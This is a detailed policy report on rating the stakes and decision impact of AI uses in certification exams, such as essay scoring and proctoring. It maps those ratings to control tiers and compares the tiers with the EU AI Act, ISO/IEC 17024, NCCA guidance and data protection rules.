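The information from one question is P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. A question Dana has a 50% chance of answering correctly gives 0.25, while one she has a 90% chance of answering correctly gives only 0.09, because the likely correct answer would reveal little. The program therefore picks a question with a difficulty close to its current estimate of her ability, updates the estimate after her answer, and repeats. A psychometrician with the same data could work through every step by hand.

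Even so, "predefined rules" is not a sufficient test. NCCA's own definition of AI includes "rules-based expert systems", so a system can follow rules and still count as AI. The difficulty values in an adaptive test also come from data, usually the answers of earlier candidates. An essay-scoring model whose settings the vendor has frozen before exam day is predefined too, in that it treats the same essay the same way each time. Zhu draws a more helpful distinction between rules that people encode and AI, which learns rules and infers beyond them.

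For scoring, a more precise test is whether people have already judged every answer a candidate could give. Experts have judged every option in a multiple-choice question. An essay question has unlimited possible answers, so the model has to score texts no expert has seen. Short answers can be scored either way. Software that accepts only the spellings on an approved list applies human judgements, but a model that decides whether an unlisted phrase means the same thing makes its own.

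England's A-level grades in 2020 show why a fixed formula doesn't count as human judgement just because people designed it. Teachers supplied a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. According to Pannone Corporate's *A for algorithm or U for unfair?*, the exams regulator Ofqual then used an algorithm that compared those grades with the school's past results and allocated standardised grades by rank. Ofqual's position, according to an ICO statement in Computer Weekly, was that this was not automated decision-making because teachers and exam board officers were involved in the grades. But the formula could replace a teacher's grade with one that nobody had judged the student to deserve, so on the scale used here it counts as deciding the grade.

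By this test, conventional multiple-choice scoring falls outside the scale, and NCCA's exclusion is reasonable for traditional adaptive tests, because experts have judged every answer and specialists can inspect the rules that choose the questions and calculate the score. If a vendor replaced those rules with a model that had learned to pick questions in ways the staff could not explain, the body should classify the new function as an AI use, even if the product is still called an adaptive test. Bodies accredited under ISO/IEC 17024 must also check the definition of AI in the 2026 edition, which Melconian describes as tailored to that standard.

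Methods that fall outside the scale can still produce errors, so they need ordinary quality checks. For example, a wrong entry in the answer key means that every correct answer to that question is marked wrong, with or without AI.

### Whether the levels form a ladder

Generating arguably can do more harm than uses at higher levels, even though the four levels seem to run from least to most dangerous and generating is the lowest. A bad question can harm every candidate at once, while a bad recommendation harms only one. Suppose experts approve an AI-drafted question without noticing that its key is wrong, and 5,000 people take the exam. If 100 of the candidates who answered correctly finish one point below the cut score, that error has caused 100 false fails, whereas an examiner who accepts one harsh essay score has caused at most one.

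The objection is right about harm, but the scale measures how far AI displaces human judgement. Experts considered the faulty question and made a mistake, so the AI did not displace their judgement. The number of people affected also does not consistently rise with the level, since a scoring model can repeat one bad recommendation thousands of times.

Generating is better seen as a separate branch, because it concerns exam material while the other levels concern candidates. Supporting, recommending and deciding can be ordered by the person's role. The person starts with the evidence in a supporting use and with the AI's proposal in a recommending use, and a deciding use needs no person. This order may not match how much the AI influences the outcome. A vivid cheating alert may sway a nervous proctor more than a proposed score sways an examiner who has already made up her mind.

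A credentialing body should therefore not assume that "generating" means "low risk". It can record next to each level how many candidates one undetected error would affect. For the faulty question that number is 5,000, which justifies a more careful expert review than the level alone would suggest.

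## Combining the two ratings into a level of control

Once a credentialing body has rated the stakes of an assessment and the decision impact level of an AI use, it needs a rule that turns the two ratings into a control tier, meaning the oversight, evidence and records the use requires. Governments and medical regulators have developed similar schemes for public services, medical software and drug applications. None covers exams, but each combines the seriousness of a decision with the machine's role in it.

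### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before an automated system makes, or helps to make, an administrative decision about a client. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The department finds its impact level in three steps:

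1. It adds up the risk points to get a raw impact score.
2. If it has at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score.
3. It converts the result to a percentage of the maximum and reads off the level.

| Level | Score | Human involvement | Peer review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | System may decide without direct human involvement | None | None |
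| II (moderate) | 26–50% | System may decide without direct human involvement | At least one expert | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A person must make the final decision | At least one expert | Deputy head |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A person must make the final decision | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

The duties in the table come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024), a proposal for that amendment, kept the rule on final decisions and the number of experts. It added approval by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II and required departments to document every human override. Peer review and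 human involvement still vary with the level in the current tool, but its clause numbers do not match the proposal's, so other details may have changed before adoption.

A single mitigation point can determine whether a person has to make the final decision. Suppose a department's system has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. Its 61 mitigation points are 79% of those available, so it gets no deduction. One more point would take it past 80% and lower its score to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum. The system would then drop to Level II, which doesn't require a person to make the final decision.

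The stakes and the machine's role both count toward a single score. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions on whether automation is full or partial, whether the decision concerns a licence, and how long its effects last. But the questions about the decision and its impact account for only 60 of the 169 points. A system with the worst possible answer to every one of them, and no points elsewhere, would score 36% and be rated Level II. That is unlikely in practice, because a system that uses personal data will score points for doing so, but it shows how mild answers elsewhere can lower the rating of a system with severe consequences.

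Two other features would suit a credentialing body badly. Departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose its lowest-scoring option, which rewards them for not finding out. Scores are hard to compare over time. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum score of 126, so a raw score of 40 that would have meant Level II then would mean Level I now.

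### Medical software and drug applications

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, uses a table instead of a points total to categorise medical software by the patient's situation and the significance of the software's information to the healthcare decision (IMDRF, 2014). A manufacturer first states what the software is for, then decides how serious the condition is and what clinicians will do with the output. The manufacturer uses these two answers to find the category in the table. The table below is reworded from the version that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reproduces. According to the FDA, Level IV has the highest impact on patients or public health.

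| What the software's output does | Condition is not serious | Condition is serious | Condition is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds information for clinicians | I | I | II |
| Guides the next steps in care | I | II | III |
| Leads directly to a diagnosis or treatment | II | III | IV |

Software that diagnoses a stroke would be at Level IV, because the situation is critical and treatment follows directly from the output. Software that gives background information about the same patient would be at Level II. IMDRF (2025) called the 2014 scheme a "possible risk categorization framework". It also adds considerations for identifying hazards in the software's design and intended use that the two ratings alone could miss.

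The FDA took a related approach to AI in drug applications. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, assesses a model's risk from two factors. Model influence is how much the AI's evidence contributes relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. In one example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go without inpatient monitoring for a life-threatening reaction, so both factors are high. FDA guidance is not binding even in final form, and a final version may have replaced this draft.

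Unlike the decision impact level, model influence depends on other evidence as well as on people. Suppose two exams release AI essay scores without review, but the essay is worth 10% of the marks in one and all of them in the other. Both uses are at the "deciding" level, yet the first can change the result only for candidates whose other marks put them close enough to the cut score. A credentialing body can record the weight of the AI-scored part beside the level, as it would record how many candidates one error could affect.

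### Why multiplying the ratings misleads

Numbering the two ratings and multiplying them is the simplest way to combine them, but it can give the same score to uses that need different controls. With stakes from 1 to 3 and decision impact from 1 to 4, drafting questions for a licence exam scores 3 × 1 = 3, and recommending a score in a practice test scores 1 × 3 = 3. The licence exam needs stricter controls because a faulty question can deprive people of their livelihoods, while a bad practice score may waste some study time.

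The numbers only indicate order, so they don't establish that a licence exam is exactly three times as serious as a practice test. If the body numbered the stakes bands 1, 3 and 9 instead, the same two uses would score 9 and 3, although neither exam had changed. Adding the ratings has the same weakness, since 3 + 1 and 1 + 3 are also equal.

With a lookup table, the body can choose a tier for each pair of ratings and defend that choice directly. It needs to choose the entries as carefully as it would a formula, because a table can contain the same misleading ties as multiplication. In the IMDRF table, for example, informing care in a critical situation and treating a non-serious condition are both Level II. If the rows and columns are numbered from 1 to 3, multiplying them gives exactly the same categories as the table: 9 is Level IV, 6 is Level III, 3 and 4 are Level II, and anything lower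 is Level I.

A minimum rule sets a control that applies whenever one condition holds, however mild everything else is. Canada's requirement for a human final decision at Levels III and IV is an example, although it depends on a points total that mild answers can lower. A credentialing body could tie such a rule directly to the stakes. But minimum rules accumulate, and staff may struggle to see which of a dozen applies. Adding a few minimum rules to a short table avoids most of these problems.

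### An illustrative grid with four control tiers

The grid below is an illustration. No regulator or accreditor has adopted it, and a body with different risks could reasonably fill in some cells differently.

| Stakes | Generating | Supporting | Recommending | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| Medium | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
| High | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |

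The stakes rating sets the starting tier. Uses rated "Generating" move down one tier where possible, because experts approve the material before it reaches a candidate. Uses rated "Deciding" move up one tier, because most results take effect without anyone examining them.

Supporting and recommending share a tier in every row because the distinction between them can depend on one field on the reviewer's screen, such as an estimated score beside an essay. If their tiers differed, a vendor could reduce the required controls by hiding a score that still influenced what the software highlighted. The reviewer's task and the mistakes to look for still differ between the two levels.

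| Tier | Who reviews | Evidence before use | Detail of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A named staff member checks a sample and handles complaints | A trial on typical cases and a written reason for the rating | The tool, its version, its purpose and known problems |
| 2 | A trained reviewer checks each output before it counts, or a set sample if the use is deciding | A risk assessment and a comparison with expert judgements on the body's own material | Each output, who reviewed it and what changed |
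| 3 | A qualified expert checks each output against the original evidence, and a second expert repeats a sample without seeing the AI's answer | A validity study that covers candidates near the cut score and different groups of candidates | Enough to reconstruct any candidate's result |
| 4 | As in Tier 3, with outside experts also rechecking a sample from each exam cycle | An independent evaluation, a trial alongside human scoring, and approval by the governing board | As in Tier 3, in a form that an outside auditor can test |

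Experts must approve all generated exam material, even at Tier 1, because a use without that approval would not be classified as generating. Tier 1 also covers feedback that goes straight to a learner, and for this feedback it is enough to check a sample.

Tiers 3 and 4 need an adjustment for deciding uses, because if experts reviewed every result, the AI would only be recommending. Instead, before release, experts review every proposed fail, every score near the cut score, and a random sample of the clear passes, because errors in those passes bring no appeals. The AI then recommends in the reviewed cases and decides in the rest.

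Naming a reviewer in a table does not ensure that the review is effective. The European Union's data protection supervisor has published a checklist of features that can make human oversight as effective as possible (EDPS, 2026). The checklist is meant for finding gaps, not for formal compliance checks, so a credentialing body could use it to examine the review arrangements within a tier.

Four minimum rules apply on top of the grid, and none of them can lower a tier:

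- If generated questions count towards scores without an unscored trial first, the use goes up one tier.
- As with stakes, an uncertain decision impact level counts as the higher of the plausible ones.
- If a law or accreditor requires more than the tier does, the stricter requirement applies.
- Good controls do not reduce the rating that called for them.

The last rule departs from Canada's 15% deduction. Without the rule, a body could promise careful human review to get a lower tier, then cut the review because the lower tier does not require it. The Canadian scheme partly guards against this. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat states that carrying out the measures required for a level does not change the level, and that a department can change it only by completing a new assessment.

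### Six uses on the grid

Suppose a certifier runs a nursing licence exam, an online practice test and a micro-credential in using a software product. It wants to classify six AI uses.

| AI use | Stakes | Decision impact level | Tier | What would change the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting licence exam questions | High | Generating | 2 | Tier 3 if questions count without an unscored trial |
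| Flagging possible cheating in the licence exam | High | Supporting | 3 | Tier 4 if proctors watch only the flagged clips |
| Proposing essay scores in the licence exam | High | Recommending | 3 | Tier 4 if examiners have no time to read the essays |
| Passing or failing licence candidates automatically | High | Deciding | 4 | Tier 3 if an examiner considers every result |
| Giving written feedback on the practice test | Low | Supporting | 1 | Tier 2 if the software also sets the score |
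| Scoring the micro-credential automatically | Medium | Deciding | 3 | Tier 4 if employers start to require the credential |

In an unscored trial, candidates answer a newly drafted question before it counts. If most of the strongest candidates choose an answer other than the key, the experts can check the key before it harms anyone. If there is no trial, question drafting moves to Tier 3, and a second expert answers a sample of the questions without seeing the AI's key.

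The cheating flags and proposed scores are in the same tier but need different evidence. The certifier has to know how often the software flags innocent candidates, and whether it does so more often for some groups. It also has to know how closely the proposed scores match those given by examiners who did not see them.

The fourth use covers a system that both scores the exam and issues the result. The scale doesn't apply to comparing a total score with a fixed cut score, but if AI produced any part of the total, the certifier must still rate the AI scoring.

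Tier 4 is demanding enough that many bodies would choose to have examiners consider every result instead. That would reclassify the use as recommending and move it to Tier 3, but only if the examiners had the time and authority to change the outcome. In Canada, bodies would not have this choice for a use rated Level III or IV, because a person would have to make the final decision.

Practice feedback is rated as supporting because the learner decides what to do with the comments. The certifier needs only a short trial, a sample check and a brief record. More controls would cost money that the certifier could spend on checks for the licence exam.

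The micro-credential illustrates how much expert time a deciding use takes at Tier 3. Suppose 2,000 people take it, of whom 300 fail and another 100 pass by a few points. Experts review those 400 results before release, along with 80 (5%) of the other 1,600. At ten minutes each, the 480 reviews take 80 hours. Having people review all 2,000 would take about 333 hours, so the certifier saves roughly three quarters of the time. A second expert's blind check would add a little time.

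### When one AI use feeds another

Classifying each use separately can hide a problem when one system relies on another's output. Suppose the licence exam includes a spoken answer. One AI transcribes the answer, a second scores the transcript, and the score counts automatically. Transcription on its own looks like a supporting use because it supplies information and proposes no score. But if the first AI transcribes "do not give insulin" as "do give insulin", the second may fail a nurse who answered correctly.

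Existing schemes handle such links in different ways. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes or supports a decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot leave out an early step. IMDRF gives medical software its own category even when it is a module in a larger system. This keeps the classification simple but gives less weight to what the larger system does with the module's errors.

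A workable rule for credentialing is to give an AI use the highest tier of any later use that relies on its output, unless a qualified person first checks that output against the original evidence. The transcription therefore gets Tier 4, like the automatic scoring that follows it. If an examiner listened to each recording and corrected the transcript, the transcription would get Tier 3, its normal tier as a supporting use in a licence exam. Reading only the transcript would not be enough, because the altered sentence about insulin looks normal on the page.

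Automatic scoring's Tier 4 rating does not extend to question drafting, because experts approve each question before any answers are scored. But if AI also drafts the marking guide and a scoring model applies it, the experts must check the guide as carefully as the questions. Otherwise both systems could repeat the same mistake, and their agreement would look like evidence that the marking is correct.

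The rule also covers AI that chooses which results people review. Suppose one model scores essays and another sends only the doubtful scores to examiners. The second model never proposes a score, but it releases every score it does not send on, so it should get the same tier as the automatic scoring.

The body should test the whole chain as well as its parts. If transcription seriously distorts 4% of answers and the scoring model makes a serious error on 5% of accurate transcripts, 8.8% of answers have at least one of these errors (1 − 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.088). The chain would then exceed a 6% limit even though each system meets it alone. The rate could also be much higher than this average for candidates whose accents the transcription system handles poorly.

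### Criticism of risk matrices

The grid resembles a risk matrix, a table that usually plots the probability of a harm against its severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox argued that these tables can lead to poor decisions. He calculated that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

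For example, one software fault has a 40% chance of wrongly failing 40 candidates, and another has a 10% chance of wrongly failing 60. The expected number of wrongly failed candidates is 16 for the first fault and 6 for the second. A matrix that divides probability at 50% and severity at 50 candidates rates both faults low in probability, but rates the first low in severity and the second high. It therefore ranks the second fault higher, although the first is expected to wrongly fail more than twice as many candidates.

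Other researchers have tried to repair risk matrices instead of abandoning them. Levine (2012), in *Improving Risk Matrices*, proposed logarithmic scales, where each band might cover values ten times larger than the one below. These suit risks that range from one affected person to many thousands. Duijm (2015), in *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices*, accepted many of the matrices' weaknesses and recommended plotting risks on continuous scales, which avoids abrupt jumps between cells. Both repairs require estimates of probability and harm, which a credentialing body often lacks before it has used the AI.

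Cox's mathematical argument applies only partly to the grid, because the decision impact level is not a probability. The grid sets minimum controls for each type of use. Its tiers do not rank uses by expected harm, since an AI that makes the decision might make fewer errors than human examiners.

Cox's objections to coarse categories and subjective ratings do apply. Two reviewers might disagree about whether a micro-credential has medium or high stakes, which could change its tier. Cox also found that matrices can perform worse than random choice when probability and severity move in opposite directions. The grid could have a similar problem, since bodies that keep AI away from decisions when the stakes are high will have few uses in the corners where the tiers differ most. For instance, drafting licence questions, supporting the examiners of a micro-credential and automatically scoring a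 practice test all get Tier 2, so the tier does not help a certifier that can afford to improve only one of them. The certifier should compare their measured error rates, the number of people affected and the harm from each error.

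## What laws and accreditation rules require

A credentialing body chooses its own control tiers, but a law or accreditation rule may require more. These rules use their own criteria instead of the two ratings described above. The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its purpose, under data protection law it matters whether a person took a real part in the decision, and accreditors limit what a certification body may leave to software. An AI use can therefore satisfy one set of rules and break another.

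### When the EU AI Act starts to apply

The AI Act, published in July 2024, bans some uses of AI and classes others as "high-risk". High-risk systems are legal, but the companies that supply them (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers) have extra duties. Annex III lists high-risk purposes in eight areas, including education and employment.

The duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The EU postponed them in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because technical standards were late. The Act presumes that a system built to an official EU standard meets the matching legal requirements, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one such standard, on quality management.

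Lawmakers fixed the date instead of tying it to the standards, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. It also describes a transitional rule under which a high-risk system already on the market before the start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An essay scorer that a certifier bought in 2026 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, while one launched in 2028 would have to comply at once. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include government licensing boards, have a separate rule.

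Other parts of the Act already apply. For instance, since August 2026 it has required that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, such as a chatbot that answers candidates' questions.

### High-risk uses in education

The most detailed guide to Annex III is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission presented the draft in May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that there is no formal timetable for adoption, although the compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding. The part of the draft on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI*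 (2026), acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Annex III lists four high-risk uses in education and vocational training:

- deciding who gets into an institution or programme, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access
- monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

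For the second use, the Commission distinguishes summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which gives feedback to help people learn. AI is high-risk only if it contributes to a summative result, which includes intermediate grades that count towards the final one. In one of the draft's examples, a learning assistant gives students feedback and a report at the end of each unit. It is high-risk because the teacher also uses the reports to decide final grades.

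Unlike the decision impact scale, the Act puts systems that recommend and systems that decide in the same legal category. According to the Commission, a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls within Annex III, and human involvement can't change that purpose. The draft's examples of high-risk systems include placement tools whose advice teachers may override and a system that only proposes grades.

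Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight for every system classified as high-risk. Because this duty follows from the classification, a vendor cannot escape the rules by writing "a human reviews all outputs" in the manual. The drawback is that a certifier that pays for careful review gets no lighter classification than one whose examiner approves 400 scores in an hour.

The proctoring entry covers exams taken at test centres or remotely, whether the software works live or on a recording. The Commission limits the entry to supervised tests, so checking coursework for plagiarism is not covered. A typical high-risk example is software that proctors a certification exam through facial recognition, keystroke analysis and screen monitoring. Such software often rates only as "supporting" on the decision impact scale.

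The EU AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a proctoring tool may be illegal. The high-risk rules allow an alert for a second voice in the room, but a college that buys software to flag "anxious" candidates risks breaking the ban. Legal 500 gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

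### Exceptions and the profiling limit

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt an Annex III system if it judges that the system meets any one of four conditions. The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, because they are meant for systems that do not materially influence the outcome. The examples below come from the draft.

| Condition | Exempt example | What would go too far |
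|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Averaging grades that a student has already received | Scoring or ranking the material itself |
| Improving finished human work | Checking a teacher's exam for ambiguous wording | Changing the exam's content or difficulty |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Flagging a teacher whose grading suddenly changes | Changing the grades without proper human review |
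| Preparatory task | Suggesting questions an educator could use to assess a student's readiness | Recommending an outcome for a particular student |

The last condition covers fewer tools than the supporting level of the decision impact scale. The Commission accepts general information, such as references to the relevant rules, but not "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case". A proposed score of 62 for Dana's essay clearly fails. A tool that highlights the passages where she discusses image quality counts as supporting, but it would probably fail too because it analyses her essay.

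The draft comes closest to defining token review under the third condition. Human review must be "meaningful and comprehensive", and the reviewer must consider the AI's finding together with everything that went into the original assessment. The system must also give information about any discrepancy it flags. If software reports that one examiner's scores fell by eight points on a single afternoon, a senior examiner would meet the review standard by rereading the essays before changing any score, but not by just clicking "restore average".

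A system that profiles people can't use any of the four exceptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The Commission expects AI systems used in education to do this often. Scoring essays in a certification exam may count as profiling, even if a vendor argues that its scorer evaluates an essay and not a person. The exam exists to show what the candidate can do, and the draft's account of profiling includes predictions about someone's "ability to perform a task".

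The Commission treats a product's modules as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person, so splitting a product into modules doesn't exempt it either. Transcribing a spoken answer might be a narrow procedural task by itself, but not when the transcript feeds an automatic scorer. The illustrative grid's rule for chained uses is similar.

One of the exempt examples is hard to reconcile with these limits. A proctor suspects a student of copying and asks an AI system to confirm or deny it. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission regards this as improving finished human work. But a suspicion is not a finished assessment, and evaluating a particular student's behaviour looks like profiling. A certifier would be unwise to rely on this example before the final text confirms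 it.

The position of AI that drafts exam questions is also unclear. The exception for the exam checker doesn't cover it, because that exception applies only when the teacher's content stays the same. The readiness example is closer, since that tool generates questions, but an educator uses them to prepare for assessing one student, while a licence exam puts the same questions to thousands of people. A provider could also argue that writing questions falls outside Annex III because it evaluates nobody, but the Commission weakens that argument by listing the exam checker as an exempt Annex III system rather than one outside the Annex.

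### Whether the Act covers certification bodies

The Commission does not name independent certification bodies in its discussion of education, which leaves the most important question for credentialing open.

The wording favours leaving out bodies that examine people but do not train them. According to the Commission, the education entries apply only to AI used within, or in the context of, educational and vocational training institutions. An education authority normally accredits or approves these institutions, which may issue certificates on condition that the student takes part in the course. A body that examines sonographers but trains nobody does not fit this description well. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a general overview, likewise gives exam scoring as an example of AI "used in education institutions". Annex III is also exhaustive, so a use does not become high-risk just because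 it resembles a listed one.

The purpose of the rules, however, suggests that they should cover bodies that run licence exams. The rules exist because AI in education can affect a person's ability to earn a living, and a licence exam does so more directly than most school tests. The Commission also interprets "institution" broadly, to include private providers, online courses and non-formal adult education. Self-study software that people choose to use normally falls outside the high-risk category, but not if it leads to a credential or certification that public authorities recognise. It would be odd to regulate an app because it leads to a recognised certificate but exclude the exam body that awards the same certificate.

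Annex III's employment entries might also apply. They cover AI used to recruit, select or evaluate job candidates, and they extend to self-employed people whose access to work depends on AI. Applying them to licensing stretches the text, because awarding a licence is not recruitment, even though a licence controls access to self-employment. The case for applying them would be stronger if a vendor marketed its exam scores to hospitals for ranking applicants, because the intended purpose would then include selecting staff.

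*EU AI Act*, a notice about the consultation for the e-assessment sector, says many uses of AI in assessment "sit close to" the areas in the Act. It lists certification and workforce credentialing among the affected fields.

A certifier that also runs courses should assume that the education entries apply. If a certifier only examines, the draft's wording is better read as excluding it, but a court could give more weight to the purpose. The practical difference may be small if the vendor also sells the same scorer to colleges, because the vendor must then meet the high-risk requirements regardless. The certifier should ask the vendor in writing for the scorer's declared purpose, and should record its reasons if it concludes that the Act does not apply.

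### ISO/IEC 17024 and the rule against delegation

The published contents list of the ISO/IEC standard for certification bodies, dated March 2026, includes a clause 6.5 on AI and a clause 4.2 on responsibility for certification decisions. The open text of those clauses is ISO/IEC's draft of February 2025, and the published wording may differ from it. Under clause 6.5 of the draft, a body that uses AI in any part of the certification process must:

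- verify, manage and monitor the AI so that it produces the intended results
- validate its outcomes with subject matter experts
- ensure that staff are competent to use and oversee it
- provide human oversight
- demonstrate that its use is valid, reliable and fair
- disclose the AI to anyone who interacts with it, and obtain their acknowledgement

Other draft clauses require the body to show how it manages risks to impartiality, such as bias, and to publish the context and extent of its AI use.

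The six duties do not vary with stakes or decision impact, so they are the same for a body that uses AI to sort application forms as for one that uses it to score a nursing exam. The draft also does not specify whether experts must validate every outcome or only a sample. A control tier can set how much validation each use needs, for example a small trial for sorting the forms and a full validity study for scoring the exam.

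Clause 4.2 of the draft forbids a certification body from delegating its decisions on granting, renewing or withdrawing certification. Read with the rest of the draft, this means that people have to make these decisions. The clause could be read as banning only delegation to another organisation, which would let the body's own software decide, but a separate clause already bans outsourcing these decisions, so the ban on delegation presumably adds something. The draft also refers to "the personnel who make certification decisions", requires them to be competent, and defines personnel as individuals.

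The person who makes a certification decision does not necessarily have to make the judgement on which it depends. Suppose AI gives Dana 68 on an exam with a cut score of 70. A staff member confirms that her training record is complete, sees that her score is too low and refuses the certificate. Although a person made the certification decision, the AI's score determined the outcome, so the use is still at the deciding level.

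Under the draft, anyone who makes the certification decision must not have taken part in examining or training the candidate. The staff member who refuses Dana's certificate therefore can't be the examiner who reviewed her essay, so even a small certifier needs at least two people. A person's signature on the certificate does not replace review of the AI's score.

A better argument against leaving essay scores to AI is that the draft defines an examiner as a person competent to conduct and score an exam that requires judgement about people's competence. This definition assumes that a person scores such exams, but it does not explicitly ban automated scoring, and an accreditor would have to decide how much weight to give it.

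### Sampling or approval under the NCCA guidance

NCCA's guidance follows the order of its accreditation standards. It counts as an update to the official commentary on them, and NCCA may rely on it when finding a programme non-compliant. Much of the guidance requires people to make the final decisions, including those on governance policies, the composition of expert panels and whether to keep a question that performs badly.

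Programmes could also break some of the less prominent rules without realising it. AI used to produce training materials must have no access to confidential exam content, because NCCA requires a firewall between training and certification. Qualified people, generally bilingual experts, must approve AI translations of test content. Programmes must tell the public what part AI plays in scoring and report their AI use to NCCA in applications and annual reports. They remain accountable for AI that a vendor runs for them.

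The hardest question is how many AI outputs a person has to review, because three of the standards point in different directions:

| Standard | What NCCA requires |
|---|---|
| 5, Human Resources | Periodic audits using random or targeted samples, with human-led review of adverse decisions before they become final |
| 8, Awarding of Certification | Human review, audit and approval of any AI output that contributes to a certification decision, before the final determination |
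| 19, Scoring and Score Reporting | Audits and validation of pass/fail decisions, without individual human review of every score |

An AI essay score contributes to a certification decision, so Standard 8, read literally, requires a person to approve every score. Under Standard 19, however, a person does not need to approve every score.

A programme could plausibly reconcile them in two ways. It could have a qualified person approve a whole set of results after auditing a sample, which fits Standard 19 but weakens the word "any" in Standard 8. Or it could review each AI output individually when the decision is adverse and only sample the rest. This fits Standard 5 and Standard 7, which bars AI from making the final determination in an adverse decision. But most passes would still lack the approval that Standard 8 appears to require, unless someone also signed off the whole set.

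The choice greatly affects reviewing time. In the micro-credential example above, with 2,000 candidates and 300 fails, reviewing every score would take about 333 hours. Reviewing the 300 fails and a 5% sample of the 1,700 passes would mean 385 reviews, or about 64 hours. This assumes that a failed exam counts as an adverse decision. That is the natural meaning, but NCCA addresses it only in its commentary on another standard.

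The cheaper approach would leave 1,615 passes without individual review, so it would protect candidates from false fails better than it protects the public from false passes. For a licence exam, also checking every pass near the cut score would be safer, and Tiers 3 and 4 of the illustrative grid require this.

The most defensible reading combines the two approaches. Someone reviews each adverse decision, experts audit a sample of the others, and a qualified person then approves the full set of results before release. But a programme that relies on this reading should ask NCCA to confirm it, because an assessor could reasonably insist on the literal wording of Standard 8.

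### Data protection law and human involvement

Accredited programmes still have to work out their own legal duties. NCCA makes programmes responsible for knowing the laws that apply where they operate, and does not advise them on specific laws.

One such law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The Commission warns that AI systems in education may lead to automated decision-making under Article 22. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and the ICO's 2026 draft guidance on it contains the test of meaningful human involvement described earlier.

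This test can conflict with sampling. If a certifier has people check 5% of 2,000 AI-scored results before release, nobody considers the other 1,900. An accreditor might accept the sample as an audit of the system, but the ICO looks for meaningful involvement in each decision, and the unchecked results have none. Even the careful NCCA approach described above has this problem, because approving its 1,615 unreviewed passes as a set does not mean that anyone has considered them individually.

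The opposite conflict is also possible. If an examiner properly considers all 2,000 proposed scores, the process meets the ICO's test, but the scorer stays in the same AI Act category. A body that operates in both the UK and the EU therefore can't use the same answer about human review for both the ICO's test and AI Act classification.

### How the rules apply to the four levels

The table shows how each set of rules applies to the four decision impact levels. The AI Act column is based on the assumption that the Act's education entries cover the credentialing body.

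| Level | AI Act, as the European Commission's draft reads it | ISO/IEC 2025 draft | NCCA | ICO 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | Unclear for drafting questions; checking a teacher's exam can be exempt | Allowed under the six duties | Allowed; experts must review all generated content | Usually not relevant, as there is no decision about a person |
| Supporting | High-risk for detecting cheating in tests; general background information can be exempt | Allowed under the six duties | Allowed; human proctors required and AI may not end or invalidate an exam | Human decision, if the person considers the evidence |
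| Recommending | High-risk for scores that count towards a result | Allowed under the six duties | Allowed; how many outputs need individual approval is unclear | Human decision, if the review is meaningful |
| Deciding | High-risk, but legal with human oversight | Not allowed for the certification decision; unclear for scores | Not allowed for certification status or adverse decisions; unclear for other scores | Automated decision |

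Uses rated high-stakes are often also high-risk in law, but neither classification implies the other. The last example below has low stakes but is still legally high-risk.

| AI use | Stakes | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring essays for an independent body's nursing licence exam | High | Possibly outside, because the body is not a training institution |
| Averaging examiners' marks into the final result of a college's licence exam | High | Can be exempt as a narrow procedural task |
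| Matching a candidate's face to an ID before the same college exam | High | Can be exempt if a proctor decides what to do about a mismatch |
| Scoring a college's licence exam with a model sold since 2026 and never significantly redesigned | High | Outside the high-risk duties under the transitional rule, if the college is not a public authority |
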